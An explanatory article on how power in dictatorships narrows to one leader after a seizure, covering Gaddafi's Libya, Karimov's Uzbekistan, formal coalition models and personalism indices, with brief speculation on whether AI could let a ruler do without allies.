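# How power narrows to one person after a seizure, and whether AI speeds it up

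## What does it mean for power to become personal?

Personalism is the degree to which the leader of an authoritarian state personally controls appointments, policy and the security forces, unchecked by his allies. Personalization is a rise in personalism. Most modern dictatorships begin with several people sharing power. A group of officers overthrows a government, or a party wins an election or a civil war and then shuts out its rivals, and in the first months several people at the top can usually block one another's decisions. In some of these states they still can decades later, but in others one member of the group has come to decide alone who holds office, what the government does and whom the police arrest, and his former partners are obedient, in exile, in prison or dead.

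### The people around a dictator

*How Dictatorships Work* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2018) uses the term "seizure group" for the people who overthrow the old government and start a dictatorship, together with the organization behind them. After a military takeover, the group is the plotters plus whatever part of the army, possibly all of it, gives them quieter support. After a party takeover, it is the party's leaders and apparatus. The group brings its habits into government. Soldiers tend to install their highest-ranking officer, while party politicians have long practice in bargaining and in buying support with jobs. Many groups bring little beyond these habits. Geddes and colleagues cite the coups in Sudan in 1958 and Iraq in 1968, whose plotters had hardly thought about how they would govern, and note that sometimes more than one plotter assumes he will be the leader.

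The ruling coalition is the people whose support the leader needs at a given moment to stay in power. Just after a takeover, it is roughly the senior members of the seizure group. Later it may expand to include people who played no part in the takeover, or shrink to a few security chiefs and relatives.

A junta is a small committee, usually of military commanders, that rules collectively. After its coup of 1980, the Turkish high command formed a junta in which the service chiefs and the commander of the gendarmerie governed through a National Security Council, and officers made many of the main policy decisions. Geddes and colleagues use "coup" to mean the overthrow of a leader by members of his own regime's military, though some scholars count any removal by insiders. In a purge, the leader or the faction around him removes members of the ruling coalition or the officer corps by dismissing,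 arresting or killing them.

Geddes, Wright and Frantz define personalism as the extent to which a dictator has "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power". Escribà-Folch and Timoneda adopt this definition in *Personalism in Dictatorships*. To apply it, one asks whether the bodies that can block a leader in other dictatorships, above all the military high command and the ruling party's executive committee, can still block the dictator in question.

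So the definition concerns relations among the rulers, not how they treat everyone else. Argentina's generals, who ruled from 1976 to 1983, spent months before their coup negotiating how to share power. Geddes (1999), in *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?*, counts theirs as collective rule because senior officers never lost the power to choose the president, even though the first president tried to back out of an agreement to rotate the office. The junta's forces abducted and killed thousands of people. In Zambia, Kenneth Kaunda had far more personal control over his party than any Argentine general had over the junta. His party banned its rivals and used violence to win by-elections, but its repression was on a much smaller scale than Argentina's.

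Personalism and repression still often go together. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda include more violent repression among the outcomes that researchers have linked to personalist rule. But testing that link requires measuring personalism separately from repression, and it should be measured separately from democracy too. Wright, in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* (2021), finds that personalism is statistically independent of the usual scales running from democracy to autocracy, so knowing how undemocratic a country is does not tell us whether one man or a committee runs it.

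### From a type of regime to a matter of degree

For some time political scientists treated personalist rule as a kind of regime, which a country either had or did not have. In the best-known scheme, Geddes sorted 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries into personalist, military and single-party types, with mixed categories for cases such as Suharto's Indonesia. In a military regime, a group of officers decides who will rule and has some influence on policy. In a single-party regime, the party dominates both policy and access to office. In a personalist regime, office and its rewards depend much more on one person's discretion. He may be a military officer or have founded a party, but neither the army nor the party can make decisions independently of him.

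Geddes used these labels to explain why dictatorships end in different ways. She argued that military regimes tend to split from within, whereas personalist ones are more likely to last until the leader dies, the money runs out or somebody overthrows them by force.

The scheme handled change badly, though. Geddes argued that personalist regimes generally develop after the seizure of power, out of a struggle among rival leaders, yet classified regimes that had changed character by their later and usually more stable period. A country that spent five years under a committee and thirty under one man would therefore carry a single label for all thirty-five. This is reasonable for studying how regimes end, but it makes the data useless for studying when or why power narrowed.

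Svolik (2012), in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, made the more basic objection that such categories are "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive". A general who founds a party and then ignores it partly fits all three. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda quote Svolik's further complaint that nobody can date the shift from a military or single-party dictatorship to a personalist one very objectively, since each type measures a different aspect of politics. "Military" describes who the rulers are, while "personalist" describes how much one of them can do without the others, so a regime can become more personalist without becoming any less military.

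Criticism of this kind led researchers to treat personalism as a trait that every dictatorship has to some degree and that can rise or fall under the same leader. Geddes also adopted this approach, working with Wright and Frantz on an index that uses eight observable signs to score each dictatorship for each year. Wright separates party dominance, military rule and personalism into three dimensions that vary over time, so a general with a party can score high on more than one. The older typology is still widely used, so a finding about "personalist regimes" may rest on either the fixed label or a high score, which matters when the claim is about change.

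### Three levers

A leader who personalizes power mostly gains control over appointments, the party's top committee and the security forces.

Ambitious people try to please whoever controls appointments. The careers of ministers and colonels come to depend on one man's favour when the leader takes control of promotion from the party or officer corps and hands out high office himself, on the basis of personal loyalty.

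A leader's colleagues can use the party's executive committee to meet, refuse him and, in some parties, replace him. He can prevent this by choosing the committee's members, by limiting it to approving what he has already decided, or by doing without it. A leader can also lose this control, as Kaunda did in Zambia. Until 1967 he alone picked the committee of his United National Independence Party. The party then held its first internal elections, the new committee split along ethnic and regional lines, and Kaunda took back personal control to contain the conflict. Geddes and colleagues conclude that a leadership group cannot limit a dictator who chooses its members.

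The security forces matter because they can remove the dictator. Control of weapons and troops is spread among many officers, so he has to take the threat of removal seriously when they ask him to consult them. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda list how leaders respond: they take personal command of the security apparatus, promote officers from their own group and retire the rest, set up a guard or paramilitary force loyal only to themselves, and jail or kill officers without a fair trial.

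A leader may gain some of these powers before others. He may control the army while the party still constrains him, or control the party while the army still does. A leader who picks the officials, the committee and the generals tends to control policy too, because few people are in a position to block him.

### Libya, 1969 to 1977

Power in Libya passed from a committee to one man, Muammar Gaddafi, in less than eight years. On 1 September 1969 a secret organization of young officers, the Free Officers, overthrew King Idris. A Revolutionary Command Council chaired by Gaddafi took charge. It had twelve members by most accounts, although Vandewalle, in *Libya's Revolution in Perspective*, gives fourteen. A provisional constitution that December made the council the supreme authority and barred any court from reviewing its decisions. The constitution set no rules for who could sit on the council,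 how it should reach decisions or who would succeed the chairman.

For about five years the council governed collectively, though its members were not equals. The fullest contemporary description is the CIA's *National Intelligence Survey 49; Libya; Government and Politics*, written after the October 1973 war. The council met often and in secret, usually at the barracks outside Tripoli where Gaddafi had his office, and kept no formal minutes. Discussion was open and sometimes heated. Gaddafi invariably won on matters he felt strongly about, especially if he threatened to resign, yet the survey also records that he periodically met overwhelming objections and had to back down. His plan to merge Libya with Egypt caused the most persistent friction. *The Revolutionary Command Council (RCC)*, in the Library of Congress series Country Studies, similarly describes a body that debated until it had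 enough consensus to act, under a dominant chairman who could not simply impose his will.

Gaddafi's colleagues also ran parts of the government. Abdel Salam Jallud became prime minister in July 1972 and formed a cabinet of young, technically trained men. Other members of the council ran general intelligence, the interior ministry, the army staff and the day-to-day business of the one legal party, the Arab Socialist Union. In April 1974 a decree relieved Gaddafi of his political and administrative duties so that he could work on revolutionary theory. He kept supreme command of the armed forces, though observers abroad speculated that his power was fading.

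The council split over how to spend Libya's oil revenue, which had soared after 1973. By November 1974 the split was public. Some members wanted an orderly plan for economic development, while others, including Gaddafi, wanted to spend on Arab unity and other causes abroad. Omar al-Muhayshi, the planning minister and a companion of Gaddafi's since their schooldays, demanded cuts in the arms budget and in payments to foreign militants. Vandewalle writes that both sides looked for allies in the army. According to a history by John Cooley, excerpted in the Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada's *Libya* (1998), al-Muhayshi plotted a coup in the summer of 1975 with two other council members, Bashir Hawwadi and Awad Hamza, and about twenty officers, many from al-Muhayshi's home region of Misurata. The regime discovered the plot and arrested Hawwadi and Hamza, but al-Muhayshi escaped to Tunisia.

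It is hard to say how far the attempt had got. The first Libyan confirmation came from a council member loyal to Gaddafi, who told a Beirut magazine that al-Muhayshi had been recruiting officers, some of them relatives, as The Press reported in *Libyan coup bid report* (1975). Al-Muhayshi later denied trying to stage a coup and said the group had wanted to correct Gaddafi's errors.

There is less doubt about what followed. The council shrank to five: Gaddafi, Jallud, the army's chief of staff, his deputy, and Khuwaylidi al-Humaydi, a former interior minister. Six of the eleven men the CIA had listed two years earlier were gone, including the three accused plotters and the head of intelligence, whom the agency had ranked with Jallud as second only to Gaddafi. Through the rest of 1975 the regime purged the ministries and planning institutes of civilians and officers it suspected of disloyalty.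 The army stopped using professional and technical criteria to recruit, and members of Gaddafi's tribe, and later of his family, began to move into sensitive security posts. Vandewalle dates all these changes from the failed coup.

I would be a mistake to give the coup all the credit.

Gaddafi was already the strongest man on the council, and the CIA analysts thought his colleagues knew he could survive politically without them. Oil money had also let him spend more. Then, in 1975, the leadership lost the people who had been able to make him back down, and nobody of similar standing replaced them.

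The council formally ended later, which changed little. On 2 March 1977, a new General People's Congress of about a thousand delegates became the supreme organ of government, at least on paper. According to Country Studies, it named Gaddafi its secretary general and gave the other surviving council members seats in its secretariat. Two years later he resigned from that post and went on ruling without one. A small circle around him controlled the army, the police and the intelligence services, which were outside the system of congresses. Gaddafi's official titles made him look weaker in 1979 than in 1973, but he was stronger, because in 1973 he still had colleagues who could defeat him in an argument.

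Gaddafi replaced his partners with other people, whom he had to recruit, pay and watch. AI raises the question of whether a future leader could manage with far fewer such people. AI in use in 2026 can help a ruler's staff monitor the population and do administrative work, but soldiers and officials carry out the orders and can still refuse. No government yet has AI systems that could replace those soldiers and officials, but a leader who controlled such systems might no longer need to bargain with allies.

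## Why can allies sometimes stop a leader from taking all the power?

Allies can restrain a dictator only as long as they can get rid of him. No court or other outside authority will make him keep a promise to share power, so his allies depend on their ability to threaten him, usually with a coup. The threat is credible. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) cites a count by Svolik in which about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. Almost half of all the changes involved the military.

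Economists and political scientists have built several models of this bargaining. The models differ mainly in what they assume the allies know about the leader and one another.

### Can a junta stay a junta?

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that juntas tend to shrink to one man. One reason to expect this is that in any group that shares power, some members could combine to take the others' share. The remaining members could then do the same to each other until one man is left.

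Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin replied in *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?* (2009) that members of a junta can foresee that one removal may lead to another. A member who is asked to help remove a colleague will refuse if he expects to be removed next. The argument builds on a model of coalition formation that the three published in 2008.

In Gehlbach and colleagues' simple version of the 2008 model, each member of the ruling group has a fixed amount of power and gets a proportional share of the benefits of ruling. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can expel the rest and keep all the benefits. Those who remain cannot bind themselves not to expel more members later.

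Suppose three men, X, Y and Z, have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Expelling one of them takes more than half the total power of 12, so any two can expel the third, but no man can do it alone.

| Pair | Power against the third man | Weaker partner's share of the benefits | What could happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 7 against 5 | X's rises from 25% to 43% | Y (4) expels X (3) |
| X and Z | 8 against 4 | X's rises from 25% to 38% | Z (5) expels X (3) |
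| Y and Z | 9 against 3 | Y's rises from 33% to 44% | Z (5) expels Y (4) |

When three men share power, two of them could agree to expel the third. The weaker partner would gain from this deal if it lasted, but he turns it down because his partner could expel him as soon as the third man had gone. All three therefore stay in power, even without a constitution or any trust in each other.

The result depends heavily on the numbers. If Z's power rises from 5 to 8, he outweighs X and Y together and expels them both. The extra power might come from troops, money or, one day, AI systems that obeyed only him. A smaller change can also upset the balance. If X has a power of 4 instead of 3, X and Y can safely combine against Z because they are equals and neither can expel the other.

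The strongest member of a group can be the one the others expel. If a fourth man with a power of 10 joins the original three, X, Y and Z can expel him because they have 12 between them, and they know from the three-man case that they will be safe with each other afterwards. He can't win two of them over with a deal, because he is stronger than any two combined and could expel them later. Acemoglu and his co-authors compared this to the fall of Lavrentii Beria, the Soviet security chief, whose colleagues eliminated him after Stalin died in 1953. If a fifth man with a power of 20 joins, as a stand-in for Stalin, everyone is safe again. The other four could outvote him by 22 to 20, but the man with 10 will not help, since he would be the next to go.

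The comparison with Stalin is loose, because a man with a power of 20 in this example cannot expel anybody, whereas Stalin had many of his colleagues killed. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, judge that by the purges of 1936–38 Stalin had enough power to rule alone, and that his allies could no longer unseat him. In the example, ruling alone would take a power of more than 22.

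The model shows that a junta doesn't have to shrink to one man, but it doesn't show how often juntas do. It also assumes that everyone knows exactly how much power everyone else has, that the stronger side always wins, and that the winners lose nothing in the fight. In the model, power changes hands only when someone is expelled. Real juntas have a chairman, who can use his office to change how much power each member has, and his colleagues may not notice until it is too late to stop him.

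### Taking power out of sight

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes* (2009), Svolik starts from the problem that a leader can exploit his position to gain power at his allies' expense. The allies may try to deter him by threatening a coup, but they cannot see clearly what he is doing. Geddes and colleagues note that a dictator has the most direct access to state revenue and to the reports of all the internal security services. When he promotes an officer, his allies may not know whether he chose the officer for ability or for personal loyalty. They have reason to be suspicious. In *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), Egorov and Sonin list hiring loyalists for jobs that require competence among the common patterns of nondemocratic regimes.

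In Svolik's model, the leader repeatedly decides whether to take more than his agreed share of power. The allies see only an unreliable sign of what he has done, and they decide whether to stage a coup. A coup is their only sanction, and it may fail, so they let minor or ambiguous signs pass. If he was cheating, he starts the next round stronger. A coup is then less likely to succeed, so the allies need a worse sign before they attempt one, and eventually no sign may be bad enough. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the allies can still credibly threaten the leader and "established" once they cannot.

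Whether allies stop a leader depends a good deal on luck. Two equally ambitious leaders may take the same risks, and one loses office after a few months because a colleague happened to notice what he was doing, while the other becomes an autocrat.

The same uncertainty can bring down a leader who has cheated nobody. Boix and Svolik imagine a ruler who knows how much money there is to share, while his allies see only what he pays them, so they cannot tell a bad year from theft. To deter theft, they must be ready to rebel whenever they are not paid, even if there was no money to share. Suppose, for illustration, that one year in five is bad and that a rebellion in a bad year succeeds three times in ten. An honest ruler then has a 6% chance of losing power each year, and about a 46% chance over ten years. Both sides would be better off with regular meetings where the allies could check the accounts,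 which is part of the case for binding party rules.

Secrecy cannot fully explain why allies fail to stop a leader, because in some regimes people could see what the leader was doing and most of them still did nothing. The officers and officials around Gaddafi knew about his purge after the failed coup of 1975. Islam Karimov, the first president of independent Uzbekistan, outlawed his own ruling party.

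### When is a coup worth the risk?

An ally who is certain that the leader is cheating still has to decide whether to act. Let p be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, W the value to him of winning, C the cost of failing and S the value of staying loyal. If he rebels, he can expect pW − (1 − p)C. He should do so if that is more than S, which rearranges to:

p > (S + C)/(W + C)

These numbers are invented to illustrate the condition. Suppose W is 10 and C is 20, since failure may mean prison or death. An ally who is fairly comfortable under the leader, with S at 2, should rebel only if the chance of success is above 22/30, or about 0.73. If he comes to expect a purge and S falls to −5, the threshold drops to 15/30, or 0.5, so he should be readier to rebel.

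If being purged is as bad as failing in a coup, a purge risk of only about one in three is enough to lower S from 2 to −5.

The condition also shows why small, unnoticed gains matter in Svolik's model. Suppose a coup has an 80% chance of success at first, and the chance falls by five points each time the leader quietly takes over a regiment or ministry. After two steps it is 70%, and a comfortable ally will no longer rebel even if he finds out about everything. An ally who expects a purge will still rebel at 70%, but not after six steps, when the chance is 50%. The leader therefore does best to keep his allies comfortable until he has weakened them, because frightening them all early is much riskier.

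The formula does not explain what determines p. It depends mostly on how many other people join, and they all face the same decision. In Boix and Svolik's model of this decision, each ally privately receives a slightly inaccurate estimate of what a challenger would pay him. He joins if the estimate is above a threshold, which is the share of allies needed for success multiplied by the sum of what the ruler pays him and the punishment for failure. Rebellion is therefore less likely when the ruler pays well, when he punishes failed rebels harshly, and when more allies would have to defect for it to succeed.

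As a ruler gains power of his own, he needs less support from allies, but a larger share of them must defect to overthrow him. Suppose governing takes 60% of the power in the country, and the ruler holds 20% himself. He needs allies with another 40%, and outsiders hold the remaining 40%. A challenger who wins over all the outsiders still needs 20%, which is half of the ruler's allies. If the ruler's own power grows to 35%, he needs allies with only 25%. The challenger still needs 20% from them, so he must win over four-fifths.

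Boix and Svolik treat the allies as a large number of local notables, none of whom matters much alone. This poorly describes a twelve-man council like Libya's, where a single member might control the army staff or the intelligence service. They also leave out old loyalties and grudges among the allies, which a leader can exploit heavily.

### Bargaining with one faction at a time

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018), in *Power Concentration*, a chapter of *How Dictatorships Work*, argue that whether members of a group that seizes power can restrain its leader depends largely on how united the group is. Every group has to give someone the power to speak for the government, coordinate the ministries, settle quarrels and act in an emergency, and he can use those powers against the group. Some groups write rules in advance. Officers from professional armies may negotiate term limits and a duty to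 consult, and a man who wants to be leader has to agree because he still needs their votes and troops. Once he is leader, the rules hold only if the group can still threaten to remove him.

A united group can make that threat, and it can also promise the leader its support. Geddes and colleagues point out that consulting other officers is worthwhile for a leader only if they can promise their support in exchange. In a divided or undisciplined army, the generals cannot be sure that junior officers will obey them. The leader could consult every general and still face a coup by a junior officer, so he has less reason to consult them.

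Division among allies also lets a leader give them less in return for their support. Suppose he needs two of three factions. If they negotiate together, they can demand a large share of offices and money, and threaten to leave together if he refuses. If he negotiates with each separately, each knows that he can do without it and that the other two may settle for less. Most members will accept a worse deal than they had before, because a small share inside the ruling circle is still better than exclusion. They may not even mind much when a colleague is removed, since members can move up only by displacing someone else.

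Economists have modelled a harsher version of this. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a 2004 model by Acemoglu and others in which a ruler threatens to take tax revenue from any group that opposes him and give it to those who support him. Each group expects the others to take this bribe if it rebels, so none rebels and the ruler keeps the revenue without paying the bribe. In a 2007 model by Padró i Miquel, people put up with a bad ruler from their own ethnic or sectarian group because they fear that his fall would bring another group to power.

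Geddes and colleagues introduce their argument with the case of Uzbekistan. Karimov became head of Uzbekistan's Communist Party in 1989 with the backing of the republic's most powerful clans, regional networks that had divided up the party and the state-owned economy. He led no clan. The clan leaders chose him because they distrusted one another, and one scholar writes that they "thought of him as their puppet". Karimov had to give the most to the clan leader who most wanted to replace him. That rival became prime minister and then vice president, and his supporters dominated the legislature.

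After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, Karimov banned the Communist Party and seized its assets, which deprived many of the legislators of their privileged access to jobs. That shifted the balance of power enough for him to abolish the vice presidency and arrest some of the vice president's allies. The other clans did not defend them and went on receiving their own parts of the economy. One clan controlled oil and gas, many of the bazaars, and the cotton business, and another had much of the banking system and the tax inspectorate.

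Over the following years Karimov removed other partners, usually one or a few at a time. In 1998 he dismissed Ismail Jurabekov, the most powerful of the clan leaders. A few months later someone tried to assassinate Karimov. Observers attributed the attempt to Jurabekov, and Karimov promptly gave him his position back. No other clan made as credible a threat or won such a concession. Karimov dismissed Jurabekov again in 2004, this time permanently. About 200 families had grown very rich under the original arrangement, but by then the group that benefited was shrinking to little more than Karimov's own family.

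Uzbekistan fits the theory well, but the clans were unarmed as well as divided, so the case can't show how much their division alone mattered. Russians had controlled the Soviet army units and the KGB in the republic, which had kept the clans out of both, and no clan had its own militia. Even united clan leaders might have struggled to remove a president who had the security forces. Geddes and colleagues recognize that the lack of a military threat helped him. They also test their argument on data from many other dictatorships and report results consistent with it, which is stronger evidence than one case.

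The theory explains less about timing. Even when a group is divided from the day it takes power, its leader may wait years before moving against anyone. In Uzbekistan, Karimov got his chance only when Moscow's authority collapsed. Unity also doesn't guarantee resistance. Even if all twelve members of a council agree that the leader has gone too far, each would prefer that another member take the risk of stopping him.

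Closer cooperation among allies may provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. *Frenemies*, a doctoral dissertation at Emory University, models purges as a contest between a ruler and insiders of varying strength, and finds that coalitions among the insiders can lead to more purge attempts. In that model, both weak and strong rulers attempt purges. Geddes and colleagues expect a united group to deter the leader because it could punish him, but he may also see it as the one group that could overthrow him and attack it first.

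### Oil money and foreign protectors

A leader can also become less dependent on his allies by finding support elsewhere. Personalist dictatorships rely more on income from natural resources than other dictatorships do. Oil money might let a leader buy support directly instead of building institutions, or a leader who already rules alone might prefer drilling to diversifying the economy because new industries could make his rivals rich. *Oil income and the personalization of autocratic politics* (Fails, 2020) used yearly data to distinguish between these explanations and found that increases in oil income tend to come before increases in personalism.

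Oil money can make a leader's allies either less or more willing to rebel. In the earlier illustration, if the leader uses the money to raise the value of loyalty from 2 to 6, the chance of success needed to justify a rebellion rises from 0.73 to about 0.87. But oil also makes the country more valuable to whoever takes it over. If the value of winning also doubles to 20, the threshold falls to 0.65, lower than it was before the oil money. The leader still has an advantage because he receives the revenue first and can spend it on guards and informers, who make a coup less likely to succeed. Fails's result suggests that on average the leader gains more from the money than his rivals do, though it is a pattern over time and other changes may contribute to it.

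A foreign protector can reduce the chance of a successful coup without requiring the leader to share power at home. In his history of Libya, John Cooley credits East German military advisers with helping Gaddafi crush an uprising at Tobruk in August 1980. Casey argues in *The Durability of Client Regimes* (2020) that Soviet sponsorship made it easier for rulers to adopt measures against coups. In *Coup-Proofing in the Shadow of Intervention* (2019), Boutton links defence alliances to more purges, because a ruler who expects foreign troops to rescue him can risk provoking his own officers.

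Foreign protection may disappear for reasons unrelated to the country concerned. Boix and Svolik used the end of the Cold War as one sign of a shift in power between rulers and their allies, and a country's dependence on a few exports as another. Both were related to whether dictatorships had legislatures, in the directions their model predicted. This is indirect evidence at best, since a dictator can have a legislature without sharing power with it, as Karimov did by vetting the candidates himself.

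## How is personal rule measured, and how fast does it develop?

Geddes, Wright and Frantz based their index of personalism on the steps a leader takes to free himself from his allies. The index records answers to eight questions for each dictatorship in each year from 1946 to 2010.

| Security forces | Party and office |
|---|---|
| Does the leader personally control the security apparatus? | Does access to high office depend on loyalty to him? |
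| Does he promote officers who are loyal to him or belong to his group, or force others to retire? | Did he create a new ruling party after taking power? |
| Has he created a guard, paramilitary unit or other force loyal to himself? | Does he choose the party's executive committee? |
| Does he jail or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? | Is the committee absent, or does it merely approve his decisions? |

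Seven questions have yes-or-no answers, and the one about promoting officers has three levels. None covers how the regime treats the opposition, the press or the courts, so the score does not measure repression.

### Turning eight answers into one score

Wright scored the answers with an item-response model instead of counting the yes answers, because some answers are more informative than others. The method is best known from exams. A right answer is weak evidence of a student's ability if nearly every student gets the question right, or if good and bad students do about equally well on it. The model uses the pattern of answers to estimate these properties of the questions and each student's ability at the same time. Here the "student" is a dictator in a given year, and the "ability" is personalism.

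In the standard version of the model, the chance of a yes is

1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

where θ is the leader's personalism, b is higher for questions that rarely get a yes, and a measures how sharply the chance of a yes rises with personalism.

As an invented example, suppose a leader is equally likely to be weak (θ = −1) or dominant (θ = 1). For control of high office, let a be 2 and b be −1. A weak leader then has a 27% chance of a yes and a dominant one 95%, so a yes makes the leader about 3.5 times as likely to be dominant as weak. For having a paramilitary force, let a be 0.5 and b be 0. The chances are then 38% and 62%, so a yes makes him only about 1.6 times as likely to be dominant as weak. The model weighs the real answers in the same way and produces a score from 0 to 1.

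A score of 0.6 does not mean twice as much power as 0.3, and a leader who scores 0, the lowest possible score, may still have some personal power. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda report that Lee Kuan Yew scored 0 throughout his 25 years governing Singapore after independence, even though he made loyalty appointments in the army. Private influence hardly affects the score. If Lee's colleagues deferred to him out of respect or fear, he had no need to pack a committee or arrest an officer, and none of the eight answers would change.

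Two leaders can also reach the same score in different ways. The correlations between the eight answers are only 0.10 to 0.49, according to the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize*, which accompanies a study of failed coups. In that study's data, leaders personally controlled appointments to high office in 70% of months but had created their own party in only 17%. Some leaders inherit a party and remake it, which can give them as much control as founding one.

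### Do other measures agree?

Weeks (2014) scored regimes by the share of yes answers to the questions Geddes had originally used to classify them. Her scores change little while a leader is in office, so they are of little use for dating his accumulation of power.

Gandhi and Sumner (2020) also use an item-response model, and their scores can change from year to year. They pay more attention to political offices, such as how many the ruler holds and whether his relatives hold any, and less to the security forces. Their method smooths each leader's scores over time, which could blur a sudden jump.

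V-Dem, a research project that asks several experts to rate each country, has an index of "presidentialism". It covers both democracies and dictatorships and focuses on legal checks: whether the executive respects the constitution, whether the legislature can investigate it, and whether judges are independent. These ratings would not necessarily reflect a politburo's power to dismiss its leader.

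*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) turned six measures of personal rule into yes-or-no labels and compared them across autocracies. The correlation between the Geddes, Wright and Frantz index and Gandhi and Sumner's measure was 0.125. If each label split the cases in half, the two would agree about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The index's correlation was 0.226 with V-Dem's measure and only 0.43 with Geddes, Wright and Frantz's own older regime types. Measures of whether a country is an autocracy are much more strongly correlated, at 0.73 to 0.92.

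Some of the disagreement probably arises because reducing a scale to a yes or no loses information. But the measures also differ on major cases, such as China under Mao and Iran under both the shah and the ayatollahs, though they fairly consistently classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist. A result based on one measure may well not hold with another.

Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, objects that standard models treat each institution as having the same meaning everywhere, although a party that restrains the leader in one country may serve him in another. Kaire's model lets the weight of each indicator vary between regimes. In simulated data, the standard model's estimates of the hidden trait had 20% more error than Kaire's. The simulation assumed that regimes vary in this way, so the result shows only how much the variation would matter if it exists. Kaire's model also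 predicted held-back real observations better, which is more persuasive evidence.

Kaire also measures something different, the allies' ability to act together:

allies' influence = power shared + (cohesion × power shared)

If the leader shares no power, the allies have no influence, however united they are. If his power-sharing score is 0.8, a fall in the allies' cohesion from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces their influence from 1.52 to 0.96, even if they keep all their posts. Kaire thinks this happened in Mexico after the political reforms of 1977 brought opposition parties and stronger local authorities into the system. The ruling coalition became more divided, and later presidents were able to sideline union and oil bosses. Kaire's measure falls over these years, while the Geddes, Wright and Frantz index barely changes. On Gandhi and Sumner's measure, the allies had more influence than ever under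 two of the most dominant presidents.

In Zimbabwe, Gandhi and Sumner's measure rates Robert Mugabe's allies as weak, while Kaire's measure and the Geddes, Wright and Frantz index rate them as stronger. The stronger rating looks better now because the army and ruling party removed Mugabe in 2017, but that judgment relies on hindsight. Hindsight can also affect the coding. Someone coding Libya for 1970 knows that Gaddafi ended up ruling alone, and so may interpret a promotion made for unclear reasons as a reward for loyalty. Gaddafi's colleagues at the time didn't know how his rule would develop. The scores may therefore make a leader's rise look smoother and easier to spot than it was.

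The measures also stop at different dates. Gandhi and Sumner's data end in 2008 and the published Geddes, Wright and Frantz index in 2010, before Xi Jinping took power in China. Kaire covers 204 autocracies up to 2017. V-Dem publishes new ratings every year, but they concentrate on legal checks. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda write that personalism is rising today, but their evidence is an average that rose more or less steadily from 1950 to 2010.

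### Which moves come first?

Escribà-Folch and Timoneda used the eight answers to find the order in which 466 dictators gained their powers between 1950 and 2010. On average, personalism rose quickly in a leader's first years and levelled off after about twenty years. New leaders concentrated more on the security forces than on the party. The table lists their most common first moves on the military side.

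| First military move | Leaders | Made it in their first year | Average years in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty appointments | 139 | 84% | 9.3 |
| Loyalty appointments and control of the security apparatus | 46 | 91% | 12.5 |
| Loyalty appointments and purges | 43 | 95% | 8.9 |
| Control of the security apparatus | 42 | 81% | 11.5 |
| New paramilitary force | 10 | 70% | 12.5 |
| Purges | 7 | 100% | 3.7 |

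Most leaders who made any changes to the military began by promoting loyal officers, and most of them did so almost at once. Some of these early promotions may be arrangements the leader inherited. If a dictator takes over from his brother, for example, the senior officers may already be family loyalists, and he is recorded as having promoted loyal officers even though he hasn't promoted anyone.

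Escribà-Folch and Timoneda conclude that leaders install loyalists first "and only then conduct purges", but their figures support this less clearly than the wording suggests. Fifty leaders purged officers as part of their first move, including 43 who also promoted loyalists. Only 29 purged as a separate second move, on average about six years after the first. The data are yearly, so they cannot show which of the two those 43 leaders did first.

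The pattern on the party side is similar, except that half the dictators (231) never made a move there. Among those who did, 166 began with loyalty appointments to civilian office, 83% of them in their first year. Taking control of the party's executive committee usually took longer, more than five years on average for the 13 leaders who began with it. The most common second move was to create a party, which 28 leaders did about six years after their loyalty appointments. Fidel Castro was quicker. He gave civilian posts to loyalists in 1959 and merged the revolutionary factions into one organization under his leadership in 1961.

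Some leaders consolidate personal power much faster than others. Moussa Dadis Camara took power in Guinea in December 2008, made all four military moves within a year, and was out of power by mid-January 2010. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda suggest that his speed may have contributed to his fall. By their account, Mao installed loyalists soon after 1949 but took personal control of the military only in 1964.

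Leaders who purged as a second move ruled for 16 years on average, against fewer than seven for those who made no second military move. Eight leaders who placed loyalists and took control of the security apparatus before they purged averaged almost 23 years. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda write that purges have been "more effective" as a second move, but these averages alone don't show that patience keeps leaders in power longer.

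The comparison cannot show that, because a leader has to stay in power long enough to make a second move. Those eight leaders purged more than eight years after their first moves, so anyone who lost power sooner could not have joined the group. Suppose every leader has a one-in-ten chance of losing power each year, whatever he does. The average leader then lasts ten years. Leaders who reach their tenth year last nineteen on average, since they have already ruled for nine and can expect ten more. If some of them purge in that year, the purge will seem to have added nine years to their rule even though it had no effect. A fairer test would compare leaders who purged in their tenth year with leaders who also reached their tenth year but did not purge.

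The same caution applies to the 93 dictators, one in five, who made none of the eight moves. Leonid Brezhnev ruled the Soviet Union for 18 years and Sangoulé Lamizana ruled Burkina Faso for 14, but the other 91 lasted only 2.7 years on average. They may have fallen because they left their allies strong, or they may have been too weak to make any of the moves, or lost power before they could. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda lean towards weakness and lack of time but leave the question open.

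### What happens after a failed coup?

A leader's power can also jump years after he takes office. Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin studied what happens when he survives a coup attempt. They argue that a failed coup reveals his enemies, makes another attempt less likely to succeed, and makes allies who stayed out of it more willing to accept his protection. They used two lists of coups, which gave them 139 and 176 failed attempts.

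A dictator's score rises by an average of 0.009 in a year without a coup attempt, and by 0.06 when he survives one. The model using the longer list predicts a rise from 0.366 at the time of the coup to 0.497 two years later. At the average rate for years without a coup attempt, that rise would take more than fourteen years. The underlying scores are yearly, so the two-year figure is less precise than a monthly graph makes it look, but the *Online Appendix for The Rush to Personalize* reports similar results from yearly data.

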